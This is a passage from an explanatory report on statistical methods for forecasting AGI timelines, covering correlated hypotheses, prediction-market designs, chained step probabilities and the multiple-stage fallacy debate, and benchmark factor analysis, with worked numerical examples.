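A correlation of 0.6 would have implied an answer of 0.70 in step 2, so this forecaster's two judgements are inconsistent. The forecaster should look for the reason before averaging them. For example, the forecaster may have considered the effect of AI on AI research in one answer and only the scaling factor in the other. The experimenters could compare their participants' judgements with a correct answer, but nobody knows the true correlation between two AI milestones.

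### Scoring a joint forecast

Suppose one forecaster links A, B and C through S and another treats them as independent, but both give the same marginal probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30. If a platform scores each hypothesis separately, the two will always tie. To tell them apart, the platform has to score the probability each gave to the whole combination of outcomes.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. Scores closer to zero are better. Forecasters expect their best score when they report the probabilities they believe.

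| What happens | Linked forecast | Independent forecast | Linked score minus independent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.138 | 0.06 | +0.83 |
| A and B only | 0.122 | 0.14 | −0.14 |
| A and C only | 0.072 | 0.09 | −0.22 |
| A only | 0.168 | 0.21 | −0.22 |
| B and C only | 0.042 | 0.06 | −0.36 |
| B only | 0.098 | 0.14 | −0.36 |
| C only | 0.048 | 0.09 | −0.63 |
| None | 0.312 | 0.21 | +0.40 |

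If all three come true, the linked forecast scores better than the independent one, at −1.98 against −2.81. If only B comes true, it scores worse, at −2.32 against −1.97.

The linked forecast wins in only two of the eight rows. It gives those rows a total probability of 0.45, so a forecaster who is completely right about S would still lose this contest more often than not. But the wins are larger than most of the losses, and if the linked forecast is correct, it scores better by about 0.09 on average.

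That advantage is so small that it would take about 34 separate sets of three hypotheses, each with its own shared unknown, before the scores favoured the linked forecaster by 20 to 1 on average. AI provides only one shared unknown, S. Adding more hypotheses that depend on S is of limited help, because if nearly all of them come true, they may have been linked, or they may have been independent and more likely than both forecasters thought.

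The logarithmic score also works for conditional questions, because it adds up along a chain:

ln P(A, B, C) = ln P(A) + ln P(B | A) + ln P(C | A, B)

Suppose A, B and C all happen. The linked forecaster gave A a probability of 0.50, B 0.52 given A, and C 0.53 given A and B, while the independent forecaster gave them 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30. They tie on A, and the linked forecaster scores better on B and C. A platform can therefore score conditional forecasts one at a time, as long as it uses only those whose conditions came true. Metaculus follows this rule and scores only the branch of a conditional pair that matches the parent question's outcome, so it never tests the forecast for the other branch.

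### Combinatorial markets

In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. If A and C have separate markets, a rise in A's price doesn't change C's price until someone trades on the connection.

The economist Robin Hanson advocates combinatorial markets, which keep one joint distribution over all the questions, for instance as a Bayesian network. A bet on one question then changes the prices of the others. Suppose the market starts with our linked forecast and good news about software leads traders to raise the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.8. The market then raises the probability of C from 0.30 to 0.8 × 0.42 + 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.37, even if nobody has traded in C. Traders can also bet on the link itself by changing the probability of C given A. However, a network of hundreds of questions is hard to update, and few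 traders would find it easy to use.

### Latent-variable markets

The LessWrong writer tailcalled proposes a simpler method in *Latent variables for prediction markets* (2023). Suppose people want to know when AI will write code better than humans, and use four markets as proxies. These markets forecast when each of four events will happen: AI beats the best people on a benchmark, AI wins a programming competition, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson declares that AI codes better than people, and the number of human software engineers falls by half. If the average dates are spaced five years apart but each forecast is uncertain by decades, the events might happen in that order, five years apart, or in almost any order. The prices in four separate markets could be the same in both cases, so they can't distinguish between them.

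A latent-variable market adds an abstract factor Y, here AI's true coding ability. Nobody ever has to decide what Y turned out to be. The market works like this:

1. Someone chooses several indicators, which are ordinary questions with clear answers.
2. The market holds a distribution over Y, and for each indicator a curve that gives its probability at every value of Y. Together these determine a probability for every combination of answers.
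3. A trader who knows about AI in general changes the distribution over Y. A trader who knows that a benchmark has a loophole changes only the curve for that benchmark.
4. When all the indicators have resolved, each trader receives the logarithm of the probability that the market gave to the actual combination after the trade, minus the logarithm of the probability before it.

An example with A, B and C as the indicators and two values of Y, "S true" and "S false", shows how the payments work. The market starts by giving each of the eight combinations of A, B and C a probability of 1/8. A first trader corrects the marginals but leaves the hypotheses independent, and a second trader adds the link between them. If all three hypotheses come true, the first trader loses ln(0.06 / 0.125) = −0.73 and the second gains ln(0.138 / 0.06) = 0.83. If only B comes true, the first gains 0.11 and the second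 loses 0.36. However many people trade, the person who set up the market can't lose more than ln 8, or about 2.1 units, because each trader is paid only for the change from the previous trader's forecast.

tailcalled recommends at least three indicators, and a count of the unknowns shows why. Two yes-or-no indicators have four combinations, and so three free probabilities, but a two-valued factor with two indicators needs five numbers (one for the factor and two for each indicator). Many different versions of Y would fit equally well. With three indicators there are seven free probabilities and seven numbers. More indicators also reduce the noise. If traders think the indicators are nearly independent, the market shows this before any of them resolves, which warns people that the indicators don't measure one common thing.

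One objection is that a few ordinary and conditional markets would provide the same information. The author concedes that conditional markets seem better for calculating the probability of Y automatically from the indicators. The latent-variable market is meant to reward people's direct judgements about Y when nobody can define Y objectively.

For AI timelines, the objection is right about factors that someone can define. Abram Demski's version of S, which specifies fixed methods, about 570 times the compute and a deadline, could be a condition in an ordinary conditional market. "Current methods are enough for AGI" could not, because failing to reach AGI by a given date wouldn't settle whether it is true. A latent-variable market could handle this second version, but traders would be betting on whatever the indicators have in common, which might not be S. If all the indicators are coding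 tests, traders would be betting on progress on coding tests, even if the market's creator calls the factor something else.

Another suggestion is to collect ordinary forecasts and have a statistician fit the latent factor to them afterwards. The author doubts this would work with market prices, because traders with limited money stop trading before the price reaches what they believe. The advantage is that the statistician could try several possible factors, whereas the market commits everyone to one.

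*Potential Based Prediction Markets* (Hu, 2017) explores a similar design. It extends a standard type of automated market to cases where traders only ever observe part of the outcome and hidden variables explain the correlations.

No forecasting platform appears to have adopted latent-variable markets. tailcalled built a demonstration, discussed the idea with people at Metaculus and offered up to $10,000 for help getting it implemented. In a later review of the post, tailcalled was less enthusiastic and still wrote "if this ever gets implemented". Another reviewer thought the extra effort of betting would put traders off, since many ordinary questions already attract few forecasts. Metaculus has conditional pairs instead. In August 2024 it opened *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series with FRI's extinction question, four of the indicators and a conditional pair for each.

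### Forecasters who share sources

Suppose five forecasters each say that the evidence they have seen is three times as likely if S is true as if it is false. A reader starts with a probability of 0.4 for S, or odds of 2 to 3. If the five have seen separate evidence, the reader should multiply the odds by 3 five times, which gives a probability of 0.994. If all five have looked at the same METR chart and nothing else, the reader should multiply by 3 only once, which gives 0.67.

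Real cases fall in between. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. This ρ describes the forecasters' errors, and has nothing to do with the correlation between milestones.

| Number of forecasters | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
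| 100 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 5 | 1.7 |

With a correlation of 0.6, even a million forecasters are worth fewer than two independent ones. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) conclude more generally that when sources depend on each other, the value of each additional one can fall very quickly, and their total value may stay far below that of perfect information.

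AI forecasters can easily make the same errors, because they read the same evaluations, use the same few timeline models and discuss them with each other. In FRI's trees study, for example, the eight superforecasters had all just taken part in a long debate with people worried about AI. The pool of concerned experts came from recommendations by FRI's funder and from the effective altruism community, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk. Agreement within either group is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who had never met.

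A reader can't measure ρ for AGI dates, because AGI hasn't arrived and nobody's error is known. But the reader can ask each forecaster which evidence would change their mind. If eight out of ten say they would move their AGI date by several years on learning that METR's time horizons were misleading, those eight forecasts together provide little more evidence than one.

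## Combining steps that must all happen, or routes of which one is enough

A forecaster can also divide the arrival of AGI into steps, give each step a probability and multiply. For example, AGI by a certain date might require all of better algorithms, enough chips and no major war. Or the forecaster can list several routes to AGI and calculate the chance that at least one of them works. If a shared unknown makes the steps or routes succeed or fail together, treating them as independent gives an answer that is too low for steps and too high for routes.

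The correct formula for steps is the chain rule:

P(A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁, A₂) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁)

The chain rule of probability holds for any events, in any order, however they depend on each other. Each factor after the first is the probability that a step succeeds, given that every earlier step has succeeded.

Suppose AGI needs ten steps, and the forecaster gives each one a probability of 70% when considering it alone. If the steps are independent, the probability of all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. But the 70% may be an average over two kinds of world. Say that in half of the possible worlds progress is easy and each step has a 90% chance, while in the other half each has a 50% chance. Then

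P(all ten) = 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.5¹⁰ = 0.1743 + 0.0005 = 0.175

which is about six times the first answer. The chain rule gives the same result, with factors of 0.70, 0.76, 0.81, 0.84, 0.87, 0.88, 0.89, 0.89, 0.90 and 0.90. They rise because each success is evidence that progress is easy. After nine successes the forecaster should be more than 99% sure of it.

Each step has to be conditioned on all the earlier steps, not just the one before it. Conditioning only on the previous step would make every factor after the first 0.76 in this example, and the answer would be 5.7%. The ten marginal probabilities alone allow any answer from 0 to 70%. The upper limit is 70% because AGI can't be more likely than its least likely step, and the lower limit is 0 because the failures could be spread so that at least one step fails in every possible world.

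### An estimate of 0.4% by 2043

The best-known forecast of this kind is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (2023), by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders. They wrote it for an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work. Allyn-Feuer led AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI who had won prizes in forecasting tournaments. Their "transformative AGI" can do nearly all human work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. This is stricter than this report's definition of AGI, which doesn't require it to be cheap or have a body.

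| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| People invent a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| The cost of running an AGI falls below $25 an hour | 16% |
| People invent cheap, good robots and produce them at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
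| Delay caused by AI itself does not derail it | 90% |
| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The first five steps together have a probability of about 1.1%, and the last five together have a probability of 38%. The geometric mean of the steps' probabilities is 58%. It would have to be 79% for the overall probability to be 10%.

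Allyn-Feuer and Sanders know that almost any product of ten probabilities is small. They say their framework would be unfair if it missed parallel paths to AGI or used probabilities that were not fully conditional, but they think they have avoided both errors. Conditioning on a world on track for transformative AGI raises some of their factors and lowers others. In such a world, they expect people to build chip factories and power plants much faster than today. They also expect disruption from natural pandemics to be less likely, and disruption from war, regulation and engineered pandemics to be more likely.

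When a commenter objected that the cost of running AGI and the production of chips were strongly correlated, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed. They described AI progress, running costs and the necessary scale of manufacturing as "massively correlated", and said that their 46% forecast for chip production would have been much lower if it had been unconditional. So they did not simply multiply unconditional probabilities, but it is harder to tell whether they adjusted each one enough for the correlation.

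One commenter accepted a 30% chance that war derails progress if most advanced chips still come from Taiwan. But the commenter argued that chip production is supposed to be growing massively by that point in the chain, so an invasion of Taiwan might do less damage. The forecasters called this a great criticism and conceded that their estimate might be based too closely on today's distribution of chip factories.

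The same commenter raised a timing problem. If the first five steps have only about a 1% chance of happening by 2043, then in worlds where they do happen, they probably happen just before the deadline, which leaves little time for a war or depression afterwards. The reply was that the last five factors cover disruptions on the way to transformative AGI, in worlds that would otherwise have reached it by 2043. This makes the chain coherent, but it means that readers should judge the 70% for war as the chance that no war pushes AGI past 2043, even if there is a war in 2030.

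### Christiano's objection

In an exchange under the essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the more basic objection that the argument is unnecessarily conjunctive, meaning that it requires too many things to happen together. He thinks algorithms and compute largely substitute for each other, so "enough chips for AGI" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies how good the algorithms are. Similarly, how good robots need to be depends on the AI controlling them, since a very capable AI could manage with existing robot bodies, while a weak one would need bodies far better than any person's.

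Christiano compares the essay's method to calculating the chance that the sum of five normally distributed quantities is above its mean by assuming that each quantity must be above its own mean. If the five are independent, this gives 1/2⁵, or about 3%, but the correct answer is 50%, because a high value in one can make up for a low value in another.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had multiplied conditional probabilities, as the chain rule requires. Christiano answered that this doesn't help, and his logic is right. The chain rule would correctly give 1/32 as the probability that all five quantities are above their means, but that is the wrong event to ask about.

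An example with a harder target distinguishes this error from the error of ignoring correlation. Suppose five inputs to AGI each follow a bell curve, and AGI needs them to exceed expectations by an average of one standard deviation. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| | Independent inputs | Correlation of 0.6 between each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Every input must exceed its mean by one standard deviation | 0.01% | 2.4% |
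| Only the total has to be high enough | 1.3% | 11% |

Someone who made both mistakes would be wrong by a factor of about a thousand. Correlation spreads the total out in both directions. It raises the probability in the bottom row because the target there is above the expected total, and it would lower the probability if the target were below it.

It is less clear how far the essay makes this mistake. Christiano withdrew part of his criticism after noticing that the essay's estimate of running costs does allow for AI much more efficient than the brain. He then wondered what the 60% for inventing the algorithms measures if the 16% already covers how good they are. He assumed it could not be the chance that any algorithm would work given unlimited compute, and guessed that it might be the chance of AI software becoming about as good as nature's. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders explained that it was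 the chance of having algorithms that can learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and compute. But the word "realistic" makes the first step depend on compute too, so a forecaster could easily count the same difficulty again in the third.

The second step, fast learning, also looks optional to Christiano, because AI that learns no faster than people could still acquire most physical skills within ten years, and thousands of copies could learn at once. The reply was that an AGI developed in 2038 would have only about four years to learn nearly every job, and that some skills, such as driving a car or teaching children to swim, depend on slow feedback from the real world. On this account, the second step depends heavily on when the first one happens, and a single figure of 40% leaves that out.

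The argument cites self-driving cars more than once. A commenter pointed out that poor algorithms alone could explain why the cars had learned slowly, in which case the slow progress is not separate evidence for a bottleneck in learning. A forecaster who lowers two factors because of the same slow progress counts that evidence twice, unless the second factor is conditional on the first difficulty having been solved.

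### Helpful surprises

The essay's last five steps are all things that could go wrong. The commenter who had questioned the war estimate asked what happens if one also includes events that could put the world on track, and called them "rerailments". The opposite of a depression, for example, could bring AGI forward in much the way a depression could delay it. With three such events at 5% each, the chance of at least one is 14%, so

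P(AGI by 2043) = 0.99 × 0.14 + 0.01 × 0.38 = 0.142

The first term covers worlds that were not on track, and the second covers worlds that were. The result is more than 30 times the original estimate.

The 5% figures are probably too high because, as the commenter pointed out, if the first five steps really have a 1% chance, most worlds miss the deadline by decades, and a lucky event won't make up that much time. But 1% for each rerailment would still give about 3%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conceded that they had not explicitly given these scenarios any probability, that doing so was very reasonable, and that it would make the answer much higher. The 0.4% is therefore an estimate for one path to transformative AGI, and they offered no calculation for the others.

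### Which steps later events bear on

Developments since 2023 are mainly relevant to the first, second and fifth steps. AI models' success at long, clearly specified software tasks raises the probability of the first step, but their poor results on messier work limit the increase.

For the second step, the relevant change is the arrival of reasoning models, which practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had said that AI can learn fast when a computer can both simulate the task and calculate the score. Such problems usually meet both conditions, but swimming lessons still meet neither. So the new training methods support Christiano's view on the tasks where the two sides hardly disagreed, and provide much less evidence about the others.

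The rapid growth in the world's compute makes the fifth step more likely, although Wiblin expects that growth to become much harder to sustain by 2030. None of this evidence bears directly on cheap robots.

The most important later evidence may concern something that has no row in the table. Sanders suggested to Christiano that their biggest disagreement was how fast AI would improve itself, and that a higher rate would make the essay's conditional probabilities look too low and too independent. Christiano agreed. Fast self-improvement would raise the probabilities for algorithms, learning and running costs all at once, and perhaps those for robots and chips too. Suppose someone gives 20% to a world where it makes each of the first five steps 90% likely, and accepts the essay's numbers in the other 80%. The overall probability becomes

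0.2 × 0.9⁵ × 0.38 + 0.8 × 0.004 = 0.048

or nearly 5%, and the world with fast self-improvement provides almost all of it. Evidence about research feedback, such as how much AI coding tools speed up the work of AI companies, could therefore move this forecast more than evidence about any single step.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Several readers of the essay dismissed it as an example of the "multiple-stage fallacy". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this term in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* for listing the stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a probability, and multiplying them into a small number. His example is an August 2015 article by Nate Silver, a statistician known for election forecasts. Silver named six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. Trump had passed four of them when Yudkowsky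 wrote. Silver's estimates implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump a 74% chance of the nomination.

Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes:

1. People use the probability of a later stage as they see it today, when they should imagine a world in which all the earlier stages have succeeded. Even those who know this tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprise moves them less than living through it.
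2. They overlook other ways of reaching the outcome that skip some of the stages.
3. They prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list makes anything look unlikely. A sceptic is also tempted to make the list longer.

A shared unknown can account for the first mistake in Silver's case. Suppose there was a 25% chance that Republican voters were far keener on Trump than commentators believed. If they were, he had a 90% chance at every stage; if not, he had 37%. His average chance at each stage is still 50%, but his chance of passing all six is 13%, and after four successes his chance of passing the last two is 76%. These inputs were chosen with the outcome in mind, so they are not evidence of what Silver should have believed in 2015. The example shows that a 50% chance at each stage is compatible with a much higher forecast than multiplying those chances would give, and with a very large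 change of mind by the following spring.

Adjusting too little causes a large error in a long chain. In the ten-step example with easy and hard worlds, someone who raised each factor only half as far as necessary would get 7.4% instead of 17.5%. The third mistake caps the estimate, because a forecaster who never goes above 80% for a single step can't give more than 11% to all ten happening, whatever the evidence.

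This probably shouldn't be called a fallacy. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate of the chance that cryonics works Yudkowsky had also criticized, replied that two examples were too few and that only one had a known outcome. He noted that businesses routinely multiply the probabilities of the steps between a first visit and a sale, and that this works better than guessing the overall probability. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post recalled that top forecasters in the Good Judgement Project, a large forecasting tournament, used the method constantly. Neither reply settles the question for AGI. A business can measure its conditional probabilities using data on thousands of customers who reached each step, but no one has observed even one case in which the first five steps to transformative AGI were completed.

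Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, defends multiplying conditional probabilities. He jokingly calls the belief that the chain rule is false the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy". He thinks the real mistakes are treating optional stages as necessary and failing to condition properly, and that people who remember only the name "multiple stage fallacy" tend not to work out which mistake someone has made. He also gives an example where past successes should lower a later probability. If a team of AI developers noticed problems A, B and C only after they occurred, and then fixed each one, it is less likely to prevent problem D in advance.

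### Correlated answers among Carlsmith's reviewers

A 2023 analysis on the forum LessWrong examined whether people who give one step a high probability also tend to give the other steps high probabilities. It used reviews of a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who estimates the risk of AI takeover by multiplying the probabilities of several premises. These include that people will be able to build the relevant AI by 2070, that they will have strong incentives to do so, and that making it safe will be hard. Each reviewer gave a probability for each premise, assuming the earlier ones were true. Across reviewers, the probabilities for different premises tended to be positively correlated.

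The analyst attributes this to general beliefs that influence several answers. For example, someone who thinks incentives usually outweigh caution will expect companies both to build such systems and to deploy them carelessly. When they imagine that the first premise is false or true, they change that particular fact but not their general belief.

The analyst gave the central claims a 75% chance of being largely correct and said that readers should put almost no trust in the statistical test. The test assumes that the correlations are independent of each other, but they are not. The analyst also left out one reviewer and had to fit another's answers, which were structured differently, into Carlsmith's stages.

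The data also don't fully support the claim because reviewers who disagree about a general belief will give correlated answers even if each has conditioned perfectly. This correlation matters most to a reader who doesn't know which reviewer to believe. Suppose one reviewer gives 90% to each of six premises and another gives 50% to each. Their overall probabilities are 53% and 1.6%, and a reader who trusts them equally should average these to get 27%. If the reader instead averages their answers for each premise, getting 70% each time, and then multiplies the six averages, the result is only 12%.

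One reader of the analysis went further and argued that any forecast with six or more stages has at least a 90% chance of being a severe underestimate. The reader reached this figure through a multiple-stage argument as well, by multiplying six made-up probabilities of not underestimating a stage, which fell from 90% to 50%.

### When one route is enough

For routes, the quantity to calculate is the probability that none of them works:

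P(at least one) = 1 − P(all fail)

The chain rule also applies to the probability that every route fails, so the probability of each route after the first must be estimated given that all earlier routes have failed. In the example with hypotheses A, B and C, the probability that at least one comes true is 0.69, but it would be 0.79 if they were independent.

The gap matters for arguments that AGI will probably come soon because researchers are trying so many things. Suppose five research programmes each have a 20% chance of producing AGI by 2040. Adding the chances gives 100%, which is correct only if no two programmes could both succeed. Independence gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. But if AGI is fairly easy in half of the possible worlds, where each programme has a 35% chance, and hard in the other half, where each has 5%, then

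P(at least one) = 0.5 × (1 − 0.65⁵) + 0.5 × (1 − 0.95⁵) = 0.442 + 0.113 = 0.555

Each failure is evidence that AGI is hard. Once four programmes have failed, the fifth has a chance of only about 10%.

Middling probabilities also cause errors when any one route is enough, but here they push the total up instead of down. A forecaster who is unwilling to go below 10% for any route, and treats the routes as independent, must conclude that the chance of at least one of ten routes succeeding is at least 65%. Few people publish a calculation like this. More often, they call the case for early AGI "disjunctive", meaning that any of several routes would do, and leave the reader to assume that the total must be high. This makes the error harder to find than in a table of ten steps.

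### A checklist

For a forecast that multiplies steps:

1. Imagine that one step fails and all the others go unusually well. If AGI could still arrive in time, the step is not necessary, and the forecast should use a total or add the other path.
2. Ask for each step's probability twice, once alone and once given that all the earlier steps succeeded. If the two answers are always the same, the forecaster is assuming independence and should say why.
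3. For the last few steps, describe the world in which everything before them has happened, including the year. Check that the numbers fit that world and not today's.
4. Merge two or three neighbouring steps and estimate them as one. If the overall answer changes a lot, it depends on how finely someone cut the list.
5. Look for a piece of evidence that lowers more than one factor.
6. If the list includes events that could delay AGI, see whether it also allows for events that could hasten it.

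For a forecast that combines routes:

1. Ask what single fact would make every route fail, and how likely it is.
2. Give the last route a probability on the assumption that all the others have failed. It should usually be lower than the probability of that route alone.
3. Add the probabilities only if no two routes can both succeed.
4. Compare the total with the most likely single route. The total can't be lower, and if the routes are near-duplicates it should be hardly any higher.

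## Updating several hypotheses on one piece of evidence

When several hypotheses depend on one factor, a forecaster can update them all on a single result by updating the factor first. Take the earlier case in which A, the hypothesis about month-long software projects, came true:

1. Write down how probable the result is if the factor is true, and how probable it is if the factor is false. For A, these are 0.8 if S is true and 0.3 if it is false.
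2. Divide the first number by the second. This gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if S is true than if it is false. Here it is 2.67.
3. Convert the probability of S into odds and multiply them by the ratio. The odds rise from 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67 to 1.78.
4. Convert the odds back into a probability, 1.78 / 2.78 = 0.64.
5. Recalculate every hypothesis that depends on S, using the new weights for the two worlds. C, AGI by the end of 2032, rises from 0.30 to 0.42.

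Step 1 should come before the forecaster sees the result, because afterwards almost anything can look predictable.

Now B, the unaided research project, comes true as well. Its likelihood ratio is 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5, which raises the odds of S to 6.22 and its probability to 0.86, so

P(C | A, B) = 0.86 × 0.6 + 0.14 × 0.1 = 0.53

| Result | Combined likelihood ratio | S | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both succeed | 9.3 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
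| Only one of them succeeds | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Neither succeeds | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

With these numbers, one success and one failure cancel exactly.

The likelihood ratio applies to S, not to C. Multiplying the odds of C by 9.3 would give a probability of 0.80 for AGI by 2032, well above the maximum of 0.6 that evidence about S can justify.

### When the second result nearly repeats the first

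The ratio of 3.5 for B is right only if A and B are conditionally independent given S. Suppose instead that the research project in B is mostly software work, so that AI which can do A can usually do B too. Once A has come true, the forecaster needs a different ratio:

P(B | A, S) / P(B | A, not S)

Say these probabilities are 0.85 and 0.60, which is consistent with the overall probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 for B. The ratio is only 1.4, so B's success raises S from 0.64 to 0.72 instead of 0.86, and C from 0.42 to 0.46 instead of 0.53.

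B's failure would still matter a lot, because near-copies seldom disagree. After A's success, the likelihood ratio for B's failure is 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.375, which would lower the probability of S back to 0.40.

### Good news that lowers a forecast

A likelihood ratio compares what happened with what each hypothesis led the forecaster to expect, so fast progress can be evidence against early AGI if early AGI would have meant even faster progress. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives an example. It describes earlier arguments for very fast progress in 2025 as reasonably compelling. Such progress might have meant AI completing 8-hour tasks half the time on METR's tests by then. Actual progress was probably somewhat faster than the historical rate, but not much faster, and the paper concludes that AGI before 2029 had become substantially less likely.

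The following invented numbers show how this works with a factor that has three values:

| Underlying pace | Probability before | Probability of a year like 2025 | Probability after | AGI before 2029 at this pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Fast | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Historical | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.03 |

The year's evidence makes the historical pace less likely, but it also nearly rules out the very fast pace, which accounted for most of the chance of early AGI, so the probability of AGI before 2029 falls from 15% to 10%.

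### One ability behind many benchmark scores

Research on benchmarks suggests that when a company announces a model with ten record scores, those scores are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe each model by a single number for its capability, C_m, and each benchmark by its difficulty, D_b, and a slope, α_b. (C_m has nothing to do with hypothesis C.) Their formula for a model's score is

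score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope is steep if the benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models can share a scale even if they never took the same test, as long as other models connect their tests.

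The formula doesn't include dates or compute, yet the best models' capability rose by a fairly steady 0.55 units a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI uses the method for its continuously updated Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the index's scale is fixed at 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5.

Epoch AI's index summarizes model capabilities fairly well in a single number. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explains 81% of the variation on average. It also explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, so a forecaster who has already updated on the index should update much less on the time horizons. *Messier* (2026) derives another capability scale from a different mix of benchmarks. The two scales rank 74 models in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.84.

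Other researchers had already found common factors. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Ruan and colleagues used the main components of a table of scores in 2024 to predict other results, including how well models act as agents. In the same year, Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 among twelve tests across 591 models. Researchers don't agree on the number of factors. One study found three and another found eight, and the count depends partly on the statistical rule for when to stop adding factors.

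Zhu analysed twelve benchmarks from a public leaderboard in July 2026, using the 96 model configurations that had a score on every one. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and the standard rule gave one factor. Release date alone accounted for half of the variation in the leading factor, so a ranking of models that came out months apart is largely a ranking by date. The progress can still be real, because later models also have better data and methods.

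A single number for overall capability still misses some differences between models. Zhu tried to predict scores on each of four benchmarks of economically useful work from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement disappeared with a different family of prediction methods, though those methods predicted less well overall. Ho and colleagues found that, given their overall capability, Claude models do better than expected on a coding benchmark and worse than expected on one that involves images, while Gemini models tend to do the opposite. A new score can justify a further update only to the extent that the model's other scores don't predict it.

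### Counting scores

The formula for forecasters who share sources also applies to scores. If the correlation between any two scores is ρ, then n scores count as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten scores with a correlation of 0.7 count as 10 / 7.3, or about 1.4. Zhu's twelve benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.79, would count as about 1.2.

Suppose each of the ten scores is twice as likely if S is true as if it is false. A forecaster who starts with 0.4 for S and treats them as independent multiplies the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and ends above 0.998. With an effective number of 1.4, the multiplier is 2 to the power of 1.4, or about 2.6, and S rises to 0.63. (This is exact if the scores follow bell curves and are all equally surprising, and a reasonable approximation otherwise.)

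The right ρ is the correlation that would remain if the forecaster knew whether S is true. Nobody can measure it, because S has only one value in the actual world. The correlation across models is a rough substitute. Differences in models' size, data and training raise or lower many scores together whether or not S is true. Averaging many benchmarks can measure a model's present ability very precisely, but the forecaster may still be unsure whether more of that ability would amount to AGI.

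### The missing update

So far, the forecaster has known how strongly a success counts as evidence about S. But a success may also change the forecaster's view of how strong that evidence is. For example, Benson-Tilsen claims that the tasks language models perform need less general intelligence than people supposed. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* calls this the "missing update", because people have raised their opinion of the models without lowering their estimate of how much general intelligence the tasks need.

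His explanation is that we can't infer understanding from a language model's correct statements, as we usually can from a person's. A person who can say the right things about category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, almost certainly understands the objects it describes well enough to recognise them in a new setting, or to change one of their properties and see what follows. A language model can say the same things without these abilities, because developers optimise it for quick, easily scored tasks with plenty of examples.

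A second unknown can represent this. Suppose month-long software projects may or may not require general intelligence. If they do, AI completes them by the end of 2028 with probability 0.8 if S is true and 0.05 if it is false. If they don't, AI completes them with probability 0.8 in either case. A forecaster who gives the second possibility a one-third chance has an average of

2/3 × 0.05 + 1/3 × 0.8 = 0.30

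for A when S is false, which is the figure in the original table. When A comes true, S rises to 0.64 as before. But the probability that the task didn't require general intelligence also rises, from 0.33 to 0.53.

Because of this second change, if AI succeeds at another task of the same kind, the likelihood ratio is only 1.1 instead of 2.67, and S rises from 0.64 to 0.66. A forecaster who missed this change would use 2.67 again and get 0.83. Someone who had been certain from the start that the task required general intelligence would have made a bigger mistake, going from 0.4 to 0.91 after the first success alone.

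In his dialogue with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Demski says that he definitely agrees with something like this. The models surprised him, because he had expected AI that could converse so fluently to have much more actual understanding. This is one reason he divides the future into a shorter and a longer timeline. In the shorter one, no update is missing, because the models are crude in the way early aeroplanes and cars were, and people were right to expect understanding to accompany fluency but wrong to expect everything at once.

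Demski's surprise also led him to put more weight on small steps and less on once-a-century insights, because much of AI's progress came from making models larger. Benson-Tilsen replies that progress on benchmarks is not necessarily progress towards general intelligence. Someone who watched carriages go from one horse to eight could have predicted more powerful vehicles, but would have been wrong to expect horses to pull them.

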